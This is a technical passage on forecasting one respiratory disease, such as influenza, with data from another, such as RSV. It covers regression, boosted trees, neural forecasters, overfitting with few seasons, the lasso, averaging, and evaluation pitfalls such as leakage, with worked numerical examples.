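To forecast further ahead, direct forecasting fits a separate equation for each horizon, and recursive forecasting feeds a one-week equation its own forecast.

Without a helper disease, the two methods can agree exactly. In the earlier example, which used only the disease's own history, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and counts of 130 and 160 gave a forecast of 175 for the first week. Running the equation again gives 1.5 × 175 − 0.5 × 160 = 182.5 for the second week. Substituting the first week's equation into the second week's gives a direct two-week equation with weights 1.75 and −0.75, which also gives 1.75 × 160 − 0.75 × 130 = 182.5.

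In practice the two methods give different forecasts because the one-week equation is never exactly right. Recursion carries that equation's errors into each later week. Direct forecasting chooses the two-week weights to make two-week errors small, but it needs more equations, and its forecasts for neighbouring horizons can fail to fit together smoothly.

Adding a helper disease creates a bigger difference between recursive and direct forecasting. The one-week equation now contains c₁·x(t), so its second run needs x(t+1), next week's helper count, which is not yet known. Lim and colleagues note that recursive methods assume the future values of every input except the target are known. One solution is to forecast the helper as well, a two-stage design covered in its own section below. Direct forecasting avoids the problem because each equation uses only values that exist on the forecast date.

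### Regression with external terms

ARIMA is the traditional statistical model for a single series. It forecasts a count from the series' own past values and from the model's own past errors. ARIMAX adds external terms, which is what the X stands for. Md Iderus, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiology and seasonality of respiratory syncytial virus among hospitalized pediatric patients*, fitted one to weekly RSV cases among children in seven public hospitals in the Malaysian state of Negeri Sembilan. In rounded numbers, the model is

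RSV(t) = 16.6 − 7.9·pandemic(t) − 0.32·holidays(t) + 0.31·holidays(t−1) + 0.20·influenza(t−1) + n(t)

Here pandemic(t) is 1 in 2020 and 2021 and 0 at other times, and holidays(t) is the number of holiday days in the week. The remainder, n(t), is the ARIMA part, which depends on its two previous values, its value a year earlier and the model's four previous errors.

The influenza weight corresponds to one extra RSV case for every five extra influenza cases the week before. The hospitals averaged about four influenza cases a week, so this term usually adds less than one RSV case, while the model's typical error is about six. The one-week lag is also open to doubt. After Md Iderus and colleagues filtered both series to remove their own persistence and seasonality, RSV correlated with influenza in the same week (0.122) but not with influenza a week earlier (0.001). The model's yearly term is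 close to zero (0.05), so influenza may partly stand in for the time of year. They fitted the model to all 415 weeks and did not test it on new ones, so their results do not show that influenza improves an RSV forecast.

Its inputs illustrate the difference between values known in advance and values that have to be observed. A one-week forecast needs this week's influenza count, which is already available, but a two-week forecast needs next week's, which hasn't been observed yet. Holidays are known for any horizon, and someone has to set the pandemic term by hand.

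Many versions of the ARIMAX equation use the external series at the same date as the target, which makes it easy to test a forecast with data that would not yet have been available. *Improving COVID-19 Forecasting using eXogenous Variables* (Toutiaee, Sivaraja and colleagues, 2021) uses an equation of this kind, in which deaths on a given day depend partly on the number of patients in hospital and in intensive care that same day. Forecasting deaths ten days ahead would then require the hospital numbers ten days ahead, and a test that fills in the true later numbers does not test a forecast. The paper's other regression avoids this problem by using, at a ten-day horizon, hospital figures from 10 to 23 days before the target date.

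### Boosted trees and the lagged input table

Boosted trees have no built-in representation of time. They work on a table with one row per past week, where the last column holds the value to predict and the other columns hold the data available that week. The forecaster has to add any information about trends as columns.

Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026), in *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, set out a full recipe for weekly influenza, COVID-19 and RSV admissions in South Carolina. From each input series they make twelve columns:

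- the current value and the three before it
- the percentage change over the last week, and over the week before that
- the same two changes written as ratios
- the average of the last two weeks and of the last four
- the latest weekly change, and the difference between that change and the previous one

Two more columns hold the sine and cosine of the week number, scaled to complete one cycle a year, so that late December and early January get nearly the same values. RSV counts can be zero in summer, so when the earlier value in a ratio is zero, Saha and colleagues set the ratio to 1 and the percentage change to 0. Their averages use only the current and earlier weeks, because an average centred on the current week would include later ones.

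Shifting the admissions column up by h rows creates the answer column, which holds the target's count h weeks later. The last h weeks have no answer yet, so the model cannot train on them, but the newest row with complete inputs produces the live forecast. Each horizon has its own model, an approach called direct forecasting.

Saha and colleagues built each single-disease model from data on that disease alone. To add a helper disease, a forecaster would run its series through the same steps, which would add twelve columns. Because trees capture combinations of inputs, the model could then use RSV, for example, only when influenza is growing. The models already had between 206 and 254 columns and about 265 weeks of training data, and the next section covers the drawbacks of adding more columns.

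### Neural forecasters

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, the neural network that Lim and colleagues introduced, has separate places for each type of input. For each quantile and horizon it calculates

forecast = f(horizon, target's past, observed inputs' past, known inputs' past and future, fixed facts)

Fixed inputs might include the state or its population. The helper disease's values are observed inputs, available only up to the forecast date, while calendar inputs are known in advance. The network forecasts all horizons directly and at once, so it does not require the helper disease's future values.

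It also gives every input a positive weight at each time step, and the weights add up to 1. An unhelpful RSV series can receive a weight near zero, and its weight can differ between early winter and the peak. But the network has to estimate these weights from the same few seasons of data as everything else.

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a recurrent network that forecasts recursively. At each step, the network combines its hidden state, the previous week's count and the current week's covariates to produce a probability distribution for the current count. It then draws a random value from that distribution, uses it as the previous count in the next step, and continues to the last horizon. Repeating this many times gives many possible futures, from which the forecaster computes quantiles.

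DeepAR requires every covariate to have values for the whole forecast period, so the helper's ordinary counts cannot be used directly. A forecaster can solve this by delaying the helper series by the longest horizon. With a four-week horizon, the covariate for any week is the RSV count from four weeks earlier, which is always available. The drawback is that the forecast for next week uses RSV data from three weeks before the latest count, and the latest count is not used until the fourth step.

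Albrecht, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting severe respiratory disease hospitalizations using machine learning algorithms*, gave the Temporal Fusion Transformer and DeepAR data on nine respiratory viruses. They used these networks to forecast the daily number of patients admitted to two Auckland hospitals with severe respiratory infections, up to 21 days ahead. They describe the Temporal Fusion Transformer as taking in several series and forecasting one, and DeepAR as forecasting every series it receives, which brings DeepAR closer to a joint model.

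Albrecht and colleagues replaced each day's value with the average of that day and the previous six, which smoothed out weekend effects without using later days. The hospitals did not collect data from October to April, but the software needed unbroken series, so the researchers filled those months with zeros. They measured each virus as the share of tested patients who had it, which introduces the problem with percentages described in the previous section.

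### Matching time steps and scales

The two diseases' data often come at different intervals. Ma and colleagues had weekly ILI and daily COVID-19 data. In their first version, they spread each week's ILI over seven days using the daily pattern of COVID-19 cases from a randomly chosen earlier week. They did this 100 times and took the median forecast. The later version, *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023), assigns the weekly ILI percentage to all seven days. Neither method adds information, because the seven daily values still come from one weekly observation of ILI.

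Counts also differ in size between diseases. Plain regression can handle this, because if RSV counts are ten times smaller, a larger weight makes up for it. Penalised regression cannot, because it shrinks weights to limit overfitting, and a series with small counts needs a large weight. Trees depend only on the order of an input's values, so rescaling an input does not affect them, but rescaling the target does.

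Neural networks need inputs of similar size, so DeepAR divides each series by 1 plus its average count and multiplies the forecast back up at the end. The added 1 prevents division by zero when a series is all zeros. For counts, Salinas and colleagues use a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α measures the extra spread. With a mean of 100 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 33, compared with 10 if cases occurred independently at a steady rate.

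Toutiaee and colleagues instead model growth, measured as the logarithm of today's count minus the logarithm of the count a week earlier. A rise from 160 to 200 and a rise from 16 to 20 both become 0.22, so large and small epidemics are on the same scale.

### A worked example: influenza with RSV

Suppose a region recorded these hospital admissions last winter. The numbers are invented, and RSV peaks first.

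| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 140 | 170 | 180 | 160 |
| RSV | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

Influenza is the target and RSV the helper. RSV counts arrive a week later than influenza counts, so d = 1. The forecaster wants influenza admissions two weeks ahead and makes one row for each past week:

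| Week t | Influenza now | Latest influenza change | Latest published RSV change | Answer: influenza change over the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | +10 | +10 | +30 |
| 4 | 50 | +10 | +20 | +50 |
| 5 | 70 | +20 | +30 | +70 |
| 6 | 100 | +30 | +20 | +70 |
| 7 | 140 | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| 8 | 170 | +30 | −10 | −10 |

In week 5, the influenza count was 70, up 20 from the week before. The latest RSV count available was for week 4, when admissions had risen from 50 to 80. By week 7, influenza had reached 140, 70 more than in week 5. Weeks 1 and 2 have too little RSV history to make a row, and weeks 9 and 10 can't be used because the record ends before the influenza counts two weeks later.

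Using changes keeps the example to one weight per disease. The own-history model is

y(t+2) = y(t) + b·[y(t) − y(t−1)]

and the cross-disease model adds c·[x(t−1) − x(t−2)]. This is the general regression with two lags of each disease and some weights tied together. Choosing the weights that make the squared errors smallest gives b = 1.4 for the own-history model. With RSV included, b = 0.77 and c = 2.09.

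This winter, influenza has just risen from 110 to 150. The newest RSV counts have fallen from 110 to 100. The two forecasts are

- own history only: 150 + 1.4 × 40 = 206
- with RSV: 150 + 0.77 × 40 + 2.09 × (−10) = 160

Adding RSV to the model lowers the forecast by 46 admissions, from 206 to 160. The RSV term accounts for 21 of these, and the smaller weight on influenza's own rise accounts for the other 25. Last winter influenza usually grew fastest while RSV was growing too, so the weight on influenza's rise in the own-history model includes growth that the RSV term captures in the longer model. If RSV had instead risen by 20, the forecast with RSV would be 223, and the own-history forecast would still be 206.

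Suppose a tree trained on the same table may make one split and must keep at least two weeks in each group. The best split separates weeks when RSV rose by less than 15 from weeks when it rose by more. Influenza's change over the next two weeks averages +20 in the first group (weeks 3, 7 and 8) and +63 in the second. RSV is falling this winter, so the tree puts the current week in the first group and forecasts a rise of 20, to 170. A boosted model would add further trees.

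On last winter's six rows, the RMSE is 34 for the own-history model and 7 for the model with RSV. The gap is large because the invented influenza counts follow RSV closely and because the same rows were used to choose the weights.

The forecast also depends on how RSV is counted. Suppose hospitals test twice as many patients for RSV this winter and find twice as many cases, so the counts fall from 220 to 200 instead of from 110 to 100. The RSV change is now −20, and the forecast drops from 160 to 139, although neither epidemic has changed. A model that used the ratio of the two RSV counts would give the same forecast in both cases, because 200/220 equals 100/110.

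## Overfitting when few seasons have been observed

In the worked example, the model with RSV fit last winter's six weeks with an RMSE of 7, against 34 for the own-history model. Some of that gain is automatic, because an extra input can never raise the error on the weeks used for fitting and almost always lowers it, even when the input is pure noise. The noise matches the errors of past weeks slightly by chance, and the fitted weight reflects that match. The match doesn't carry over to new weeks, so the forecast gets worse. This is overfitting, and because of it even a helper disease that carries real information can make a forecast worse.

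### The price of an input

For least squares the price is known exactly. Suppose the forecaster has n independent past weeks and p inputs. Let s² be the noise variance, which is the variance of whatever those inputs could not explain even with perfect weights. On a new week, the average squared error is

expected squared error = s² × (n − 1) ÷ (n − p − 1)

The formula follows from a calculation by Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. The noise contributes s², and errors in the estimated weights contribute the rest. If new weeks had exactly the same input values as the past ones, these errors would add s²p/n. Because new weeks have new input values, the errors add a further s²p(p + 1) ÷ [n(n − p − 1)]. These two amounts sum to s²p ÷ (n − p − 1), an expression that also appears in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026). On the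 weeks used for fitting, the error instead averages s²(n − p)/n, which falls with every added input.

Two years of weekly counts give 104 weeks of data. A model that forecasts influenza from four lags of its own history has four inputs. Adding four lags of RSV makes eight, and adding four lags of each of eight other series, instead of RSV alone, makes 36. The two error columns below show the errors if the added inputs are useless. The last column shows how much of the noise variance the added inputs would have to remove for the larger model to match the four-input one.

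| Past weeks | Inputs | Squared error on fitted weeks | Squared error on new weeks | Cut in noise variance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 0.96 s² | 1.04 s² | – |
| 104 | 8 | 0.92 s² | 1.08 s² | 4% |
| 104 | 36 | 0.65 s² | 1.54 s² | 32% |
| 520 | 4 | 0.99 s² | 1.01 s² | – |
| 520 | 36 | 0.93 s² | 1.07 s² | 6% |

With 104 weeks of data, the 36-input model, whose extra inputs have no predictive value, has a mean squared error 32% lower than the four-input model's on the fitted weeks but 48% higher on new weeks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 admissions, the RMSE on new weeks is 30.6 admissions for the four-input model and 37.2 for the 36-input model.

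The last column comes from setting the two expected errors equal. Going from p₁ to p₂ inputs pays off only if the additions cut the noise variance by more than

(p₂ − p₁) ÷ (n − p₁ − 1)

which is 4/99 for the four RSV lags and 32/99 for the eight extra series. A real cut of 20%, the size in the earlier Granger example, would repay four extra inputs five times over with two years of data, but it would fall well short of repaying 32. With ten years of data it would repay 32 easily, but few admissions series are that long.

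### Why real data cost more

The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the inputs follow normal distributions. It also assumes that the noise has the same spread every week, that the weeks are independent, and that new weeks come from the same process as old ones. It leaves out the constant term, which adds about as much estimation error as one more input. Correlation among the inputs does not change the expected estimation error, as Rosset and Tibshirani show for normal inputs. An RSV lag that nearly duplicates an influenza lag therefore adds as much estimation error as any other input but almost no new information.

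Epidemic counts are far from normally distributed. They stay low for most of the year and rise sharply for a few weeks, and those weeks strongly influence the estimated weights. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) accounts for this in a formula for the prediction error added by estimating the weights. With 100 observations and ten inputs, the added error is about 12% of the noise variance if every observation has equal influence. Skewed inputs raise this to about 17% on average, and inputs that are both skewed and correlated with one another, as lagged case counts are, raise it to about 23%. Tipton notes that transforming the inputs can often remove much of the added error. For counts, the obvious transformation is the logarithm.

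Tipton's formula also implies that, with 104 weeks and 36 inputs, the true relation must explain about 36% of the variation in the outcome before least squares can be expected to beat the plain average, even if the inputs are evenly spread. If the outcome is the change from this week's count, as in the worked example, the plain average is close to the "same as last week" forecast. A true relation that explained 30% of the variation in those changes would be a real discovery about the two diseases, but the fitted model would still be expected to do worse than that baseline. The required share rises steeply as the number of inputs approaches the number of weeks. The South Carolina models described earlier have nearly as many inputs as training weeks, so least squares would be hopeless for them, and Saha and colleagues used boosted trees instead.

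### Weeks are not independent

This week's influenza count is mostly last week's count over again, so 100 weeks of data contain much less than 100 separate pieces of evidence. Bretherton and colleagues (1999), in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*, give a formula for how much less when the question is whether two series are correlated. If T is the number of weeks, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with its own value a week earlier, then

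effective number of pairs = T × (1 − r₁r₂) ÷ (1 + r₁r₂)

For estimating their correlation, two series of 267 weeks with week-to-week correlations of 0.9 are equivalent to about 28 independent weeks (267 × 0.19 ÷ 1.81). With 28 independent weeks, one in twenty pairs of unrelated series will have a correlation above about 0.37 or below about −0.37. If all 267 weeks were independent, these limits would be ±0.12. A forecaster who finds a correlation of 0.3 between RSV and influenza over five years and checks it against a standard table for 267 observations will find it highly significant, even though it could plausibly be due to chance.

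Series with a trend are even worse. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* describes a simulation of 10,000 random series with an upward drift. Of these, 7,519 had a correlation above 0.30 with global sea level, and 5,432 had one above 0.75. When the researchers compared year-to-year changes instead, the average correlation was zero. Using changes therefore helps with epidemics too, although an epidemic's changes are also correlated from week to week, since a rise usually follows a rise.

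Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain why a correlation between two series can't be reliably tested by shuffling the weeks of one many times and counting how often the shuffled version correlates as strongly as the real one. Shuffling destroys the persistence from week to week, so the shuffled correlations are artificially weak and the real one looks unusually strong. Their test slides one series past the other by up to r weeks in each direction and counts the alignments, including the true one, that correlate at least as strongly as the true one. Dividing that count by r + 1 gives a number that can be used like a p-value. The test requires at least one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. A winter epidemic is not stationary, so a forecaster would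 have to remove the seasonal pattern first.

Including a disease's own lags in a regression reduces the problem, because the effective number of weeks then depends on the persistence of the own-history model's errors multiplied by the helper's persistence. At a one-week horizon, a good model's errors have little persistence, so most weeks count. At four weeks, forecasts made a week apart have three weeks of surprises in common, so their errors are correlated. If that week-to-week correlation is 0.5 and the helper's is 0.9, 104 weeks are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. Using 39 as n in the break-even formula is only a rough guide, but it raises the break-even cut for four RSV lags from 4% to 12%.

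### One peak per winter

Forecasts are most useful around the peak, and each winter has one. Saha and colleagues could use the CDC's RSV admissions only from late September 2024, so by mid-2026 they had many weeks of data but only two winter peaks. Including more places does not increase the number of peaks proportionally. For instance, the thousands of rows in each of McDonald and colleagues' regressions all came from the same three weeks.

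Suppose a forecaster has three winters of data and wants an indicator that predicts whether influenza will peak early or late. An indicator that is no better than a coin toss has a one in eight chance of being right in all three winters. If the forecaster tries 20 such indicators, there is a 93% chance that at least one will be right every winter. With ten winters of data, that chance falls to 2%.

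Having few seasons also makes it hard to show that two diseases are related beyond their shared seasonality. Two winter diseases correlate because both peak at the same time of year, so a test must check whether their unusual winters coincide. *Demonstrating the Use of High-Volume Electronic Medical Claims Data* does this for influenza indicators by shuffling whole seasons at random, 1,000 times for each region, and recalculating the correlation each time. This keeps the winter pattern but breaks any link between particular years. Five seasons can be ordered in 120 ways, but three can be ordered in only six, including the true order, so even the strongest possible result would have a one-in-six probability of arising by chance.

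Some forecasters try to make up for missing seasons by simulating epidemics. The model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) had 20 distinct surveillance records and 1,240 epidemics simulated from a theory of transmission to learn from. Simulations alone gave worse forecasts than surveillance data alone. The best forecasts came from a mixture in which 30% of the training data was real, a share the modellers reached by repeating the 20 records. Altering the training data at random, for instance by rescaling the size of epidemics, generally made the forecasts worse.

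### Searching for a helper

The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the inputs before looking at the data. In practice, people try several helper diseases at several lags and keep the combination that works best. If 20 candidate series are unrelated to influenza and to one another, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding the 0.37 limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Neighbouring lags of one series are similar, so trying twelve of them counts as fewer than twelve separate attempts, but the best one will still look better than it is.

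Screening by correlation also tends to favour the wrong series. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) examines maps that link places whose weather is correlated. In one simulation, half the places had a persistence of 0.2 from one time step to the next, and the other half had 0.7. The more persistent places ended up with more links, many of them false, because their correlations vary more by chance. A forecaster who ranks candidate helper series by their correlation with the target will therefore tend to pick the smoothest ones. Taking a moving average of a helper before the comparison makes it smoother and worsens the problem.

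Searching for the best model settings can also make a model's error look too low. A boosted-tree model has a learning rate, a number of trees, a tree depth and several penalties, and modelers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest error on held-back weeks. If 25 combinations all had a true MAE of 50, and chance moved each measured MAE by about 5, the lowest of 25 independent measurements would average about 40. The measurements share the same held-back weeks, so the real gap is smaller, but the lowest one still understates the true error. Adding a helper disease usually adds settings, so the cross-disease model has more chances to get a low score by luck than the own-history model it is compared with.

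### Few lags, chosen in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose a small set of inputs before looking at the results. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, did this with data from neighbouring states as the extra inputs. They forecast the percentage of patients with ILI two weeks ahead in each US state. The own-history version used only the state's last three values. Another version added two inputs for each bordering state, showing whether its ILI had risen, fallen or stayed flat in each of the last two weeks. A third added the same two inputs for the national average. They first fitted the models to 156 in-season weeks from five winters, then refitted them every week through the 2015–16 to 2018–19 seasons.

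By the formula for the error that extra inputs add, the two national inputs need to cut the noise variance by about 1% to break even, and the twelve inputs of a state with six neighbours need to cut it by about 8%. In the linear and quantile regressions, both additions lowered the error slightly on average. The neighbours helped no more than the single national series did, and their effect varied more from state to state. They consistently improved forecasts for Idaho and consistently worsened those for Nebraska, though both states have six neighbours. In the Poisson regressions, which model counts, neither addition helped on average. Because fewer inputs add less error, one summary series (for instance, total admissions for all other respiratory viruses) may be a safer first addition than several separate ones.

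### The lasso

When there are many candidate inputs and no good reason to prefer a few, a penalty can do the choosing. The lasso picks the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors on past weeks) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, a weight must reduce the errors by more to offset what it adds to the penalty, and weights that don't reduce them enough become exactly zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves each least-squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.2, weights of 0.9, 0.25 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.05 and 0.

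The lasso's shrinkage greatly reduces the overfitting that comes from searching through many inputs, because shrinking the weights of the inputs it keeps offsets the advantage of having picked those that fit best by chance. Rosset and Tibshirani state that, for normal noise and a penalty λ fixed in advance, the gap between the error on the fitted data and the error on fresh outcomes for the same input values depends on how many inputs the lasso keeps, on average, rather than on how many it started with. The gap has the same form as for least squares with that many inputs. This guarantee does not cover a λ tuned on the same short record, or a forecaster who uses the lasso to choose the inputs and then refits them without the penalty. When two neighbouring lags of the case counts are nearly identical, which one the lasso keeps is also close to accidental, so the selected lag is weak evidence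 about how long one disease takes to affect another.

### Mpox in eight places

Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression*, applied the lasso to a very short record of mpox, a viral infection that spreads mainly through close physical contact. A vector autoregression has one equation for each series, and each equation includes past values of all the series. Here the series are mpox counts from New York City, Texas, Los Angeles County, Florida, Illinois, Georgia, San Diego County and Washington state. The study therefore tests whether a penalised model can use many extra series, but infected travellers connect these series directly, which is not true of series for two different diseases.

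The model used 25 weekly lags of all eight series, so each equation had 200 candidate inputs. The record began in January 2023 and the forecasts began in January 2024. The first 25 weeks supplied only lags, and taking week-to-week changes used up one more, which left about 26 weeks of 2023 for fitting. Least squares has no unique solution with 200 inputs and 26 weeks. Craddock and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, refitted the model every week, and made 42 two-week-ahead forecasts for each place, up to November 2024. They compared these with forecasts from a lasso that used only each place's own history and with a naive forecast, the average of the previous four weeks.

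They weighted each error by how much the smoothed case count rose that week, so weeks with flat or falling cases did not count.

| Measure, in cases a week | All eight places | Own-history lasso | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted RMSE | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Weighted MAE | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Weighted average error (negative = too low) | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

The model's RMSE was 12% lower than the own-history lasso's, a difference of a quarter of a case a week. The improvement was 44% in Washington, 25% in Los Angeles County, 19% in Illinois, 11% in San Diego County, 6% in New York City and 4% in Texas, but the model did 8% worse in Georgia and 14% worse in Florida. Washington had only 47 cases in 2024, so a few weeks could account for much of its gain. Craddock and colleagues suggest that local transmission may matter more in Florida, in which case the other places'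 counts would be noise.

The largest weights in San Diego's equation were on cases in Illinois 23 and 24 weeks earlier. Virus genomes independently supported this lag of almost six months, which would otherwise look like a chance result of searching through 200 inputs. Of 29 samples from San Diego, 19 belonged to one cluster from October and November 2023, whose ancestry traced back to virus circulating in Illinois that April. Cases also peaked in Illinois in February 2024 and then in San Diego in July. The eight-place model came closer to the July peak than the other two, which underestimated it.

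This is good evidence that the model found a real route of transmission. It is weaker evidence that the route has a fixed delay, because the record contains only two pairs of peaks and the published weights average all 42 fits, the last of which already included the July peak. The genomes confirm only one of the many links the model could have selected.

The 12% gain is probably somewhat overstated. Craddock and colleagues first smoothed every series with a centred four-week average. A centred average for the latest week needs counts from later weeks, so if they smoothed the whole record at once, the newest inputs included those later counts. The own-history lasso would have had the same advantage, but from one series instead of eight. The team also compared five smoothing choices on the same 42 test weeks and reported the results for the best, the four-week window. All three methods forecast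 too low when cases were rising, so any model that forecast higher would have scored better on a measure that ignores false alarms in flat and falling weeks.

### Shrinking towards the own-history model

The ordinary lasso penalises the target's own lags and the helper's lags equally, although the own lags are almost certain to matter and the helper's may not. A forecaster can instead penalise only the helper's weights, by minimising the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared helper weights. Penalising squared weights rather than their absolute values is called ridge regression. It shrinks the helper's weights towards zero without setting any of them exactly to zero, and as λ grows very large, the forecast approaches one based on the target's history alone.

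In the influenza example, the weights were 0.77 on influenza's latest change and 2.09 on RSV's, and the forecast was 160, compared with 206 from the own-history model. A penalty on the RSV weight with λ = 1,540 halves that weight to 1.05. The influenza weight rises to 1.09, and the forecast becomes 183, halfway between the two earlier forecasts. The forecaster chooses λ, and having only six rows from a single winter is a good reason to choose a large one.

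Shrinkage can make a model useful where least squares would not. Tipton applied the design formulas to a published study that tried to predict 624 people's personalities from their smartphone use. Because the inputs were so skewed, the formulas indicated, before anyone analysed the outcomes, that ridge regression could be expected to beat the plain average but least squares could not.

### Averaging

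Averaging several forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If K forecasts each have error variance v, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average has error variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If forecasts each have an RMSE of 30 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging two of them lowers the RMSE to 26.8 and averaging five lowers it to 24.7. Averaging more such forecasts cannot lower it below 23.2, so adding a different kind of model, whose errors are less correlated with the others, helps more than adding another similar one. Weights fitted to past performance are extra coefficients that must be estimated from the same few seasons, while equal weights need no estimation.

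With a helper disease, it is natural to average the cross-disease forecast with the own-history forecast. In the influenza example, the own-history forecast of 206 and the RSV forecast of 160 average to 183, the same number that halving the RSV weight gave. Averaging also limits the damage if the link between the diseases breaks, because the error of the average can never exceed the average of the two forecasts' errors. If influenza admissions turned out to be 220, the own-history forecast would be off by 14, the RSV forecast by 60 and their average by 37.

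Averaging within a model works similarly. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the past weeks and averages the trees. Boosting instead adds trees that fit the errors left by earlier ones, which makes it better at learning both real patterns and noise. In the South Carolina influenza forecasts, a random forest had a lower MAE than tuned boosted trees at all four horizons, though it did worse for COVID-19 two weeks ahead.

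*Flusion*, the leading entry in the CDC's 2023–24 influenza challenge, also used a plain average, taking the mean of the quantiles from two boosted-tree models and one Bayesian autoregression. Its developers attributed most of its success to the jointly trained boosted-tree model described earlier. Such pooled training adds rows to the training data, which reduces the overfitting risk from each input.

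## Deciding whether the second disease improved the forecast

A helper disease improves a forecast if the same model makes larger errors without it, on the same forecast dates, with the data as they stood on those dates. In this comparison, called an ablation, forecasters remove one component, refit the rest and score both versions. In the influenza example, they compare the model that includes RSV counts with the model that uses influenza counts alone. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes the same design for a different input, the history of data revisions, with the model type, target and training budget held fixed.

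Comparing the same model with and without the second disease requires treating both versions alike. If the forecaster tries 100 settings for boosted trees with RSV, they should also try 100 for the trees that use only influenza's own history. Neural networks and many boosted-tree models make random choices during fitting, so the forecaster should fit each version several times and compare averages. Both versions should also train on the same weeks, although this puts the own-history model at a disadvantage when the second disease's record is short. Training an own-history influenza model only on the years with RSV data isolates what RSV adds. Training one on the full influenza record shows whether a hospital would do better to ignore RSV and keep the extra years. A model with RSV can easily beat the first own-history model but do worse than the second.

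### Results that look like improvement

Studies often report a statistically significant coefficient for the helper disease, but almost any coefficient becomes significant with enough rows. Each of McDonald and colleagues' regressions had 6,426 rows. If those rows were independent, a helper that explained just 0.09% of the leftover variance would have a coefficient about 2.4 standard errors from zero. It would pass the usual test, yet lower an RMSE of 30 admissions only to 29.99. The test can also be too strict. By the break-even formula, an extra input improves the forecast once its true weight exceeds about one standard error, but the usual test requires an estimate about two standard errors from zero.

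Other studies report that the second disease improved the fit to past data. This is almost no evidence of a better forecast, because even useless inputs lower the error on the weeks used for fitting.

An improvement over a weak baseline is harder to dismiss because it is measured on new weeks, but it reflects the whole model, not just the added data. In McDonald and colleagues' study, models with an extra COVID-19 indicator had a WIS up to about 20% lower than a flat line at the latest value. A plain regression on past cases also beat the flat line, so only part of the 20% came from the indicators. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a general test of forecasting models, scores each model against two references: copying the last value, and a linear regression that uses the same covariates. Gains over the regression were much smaller overall than gains over the copied value, and the gap was largest where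 the regression forecast well.

Data on a second disease can also improve a model that still isn't worth using. In the 2021–22 FluSight season, one team entered two vector autoregressions for influenza admissions, each with a plain version and a version labelled "plusCOVID". The forecasts were submitted in real time, so they could not have benefited from later data revisions. Mathis and colleagues report relative WIS values of 1.30 with COVID-19 and 1.53 without it for one model, and 1.39 and 1.54 for the other, where the baseline scores 1.00. The added data seem to have cut the error by 10 to 15%, but all four versions did worse than the baseline. A gain of that kind may only correct a fault that a better model, using influenza history alone, might not have.

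### Replaying the forecast dates

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a model as if it were being used during past seasons. The evaluator picks an early forecast date, fits the model using only data published by then, and forecasts the next one to four weeks. These steps are repeated with the date moved ahead a week each time. The training data can grow with each step, or the oldest data can drop out as new data arrive, as in McDonald and colleagues' 21-day window. The evaluator then compares all the forecasts with the settled counts.

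Holding out randomly chosen weeks gives misleading results because it makes the test much easier than forecasting. In last winter's table, a random split might hold out week 7, which had 140 influenza admissions, and train on weeks 6 and 8, which had 100 and 170. The model would then only have to fill the gap between two known weeks.

Leakage is the use of information about the target that a forecaster could not properly have had when making the forecast. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a paper on electricity markets, cites a survey that found leakage in 17 scientific fields and sorted it into eight types. In epidemic forecasting, leakage usually occurs during data preparation.

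- **Smoothing.** A centred average includes later counts, a possible flaw in the mpox forecasts.
- **Scaling.** Suppose a forecaster divides each winter's counts by that winter's peak. Influenza in week 7 becomes 140 ÷ 180 = 0.78. Every training winter reaches exactly 1, so the model can work out that admissions will rise another 29%. The scaling factor should come only from weeks before the forecast date.
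- **Filling gaps.** Drawing a straight line across a missing RSV week uses the count that came after it.
- **Choosing lags.** If the forecaster picks the best RSV lag from the whole record, the test seasons have already influenced the model.

An ablation does not cancel these leaks. The cross-disease model has more columns, so more of them can carry information from the future.

Rolling-origin evaluation can still let later information into a forecast through data revisions, unless the evaluator also restores the old versions of the data. The textbook-length review *Forecasting* (2020) uses the term "pseudo real time" for studies that follow the order of the dates but use the latest release of the data. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reserves "simulated real-time forecasting" for studies that use the version available at each moment. The choice of version can change whether an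 input seems useful. On final data, one of McDonald and colleagues' insurance series easily beat the regression on past cases, but it did no better than that regression on the data available at the time.

### Comparing with another team's forecast

Testing a new cross-disease model against the CDC's archived combined forecasts can be unfair, because the original forecasters worked with first estimates and the new model usually gets corrected ones.

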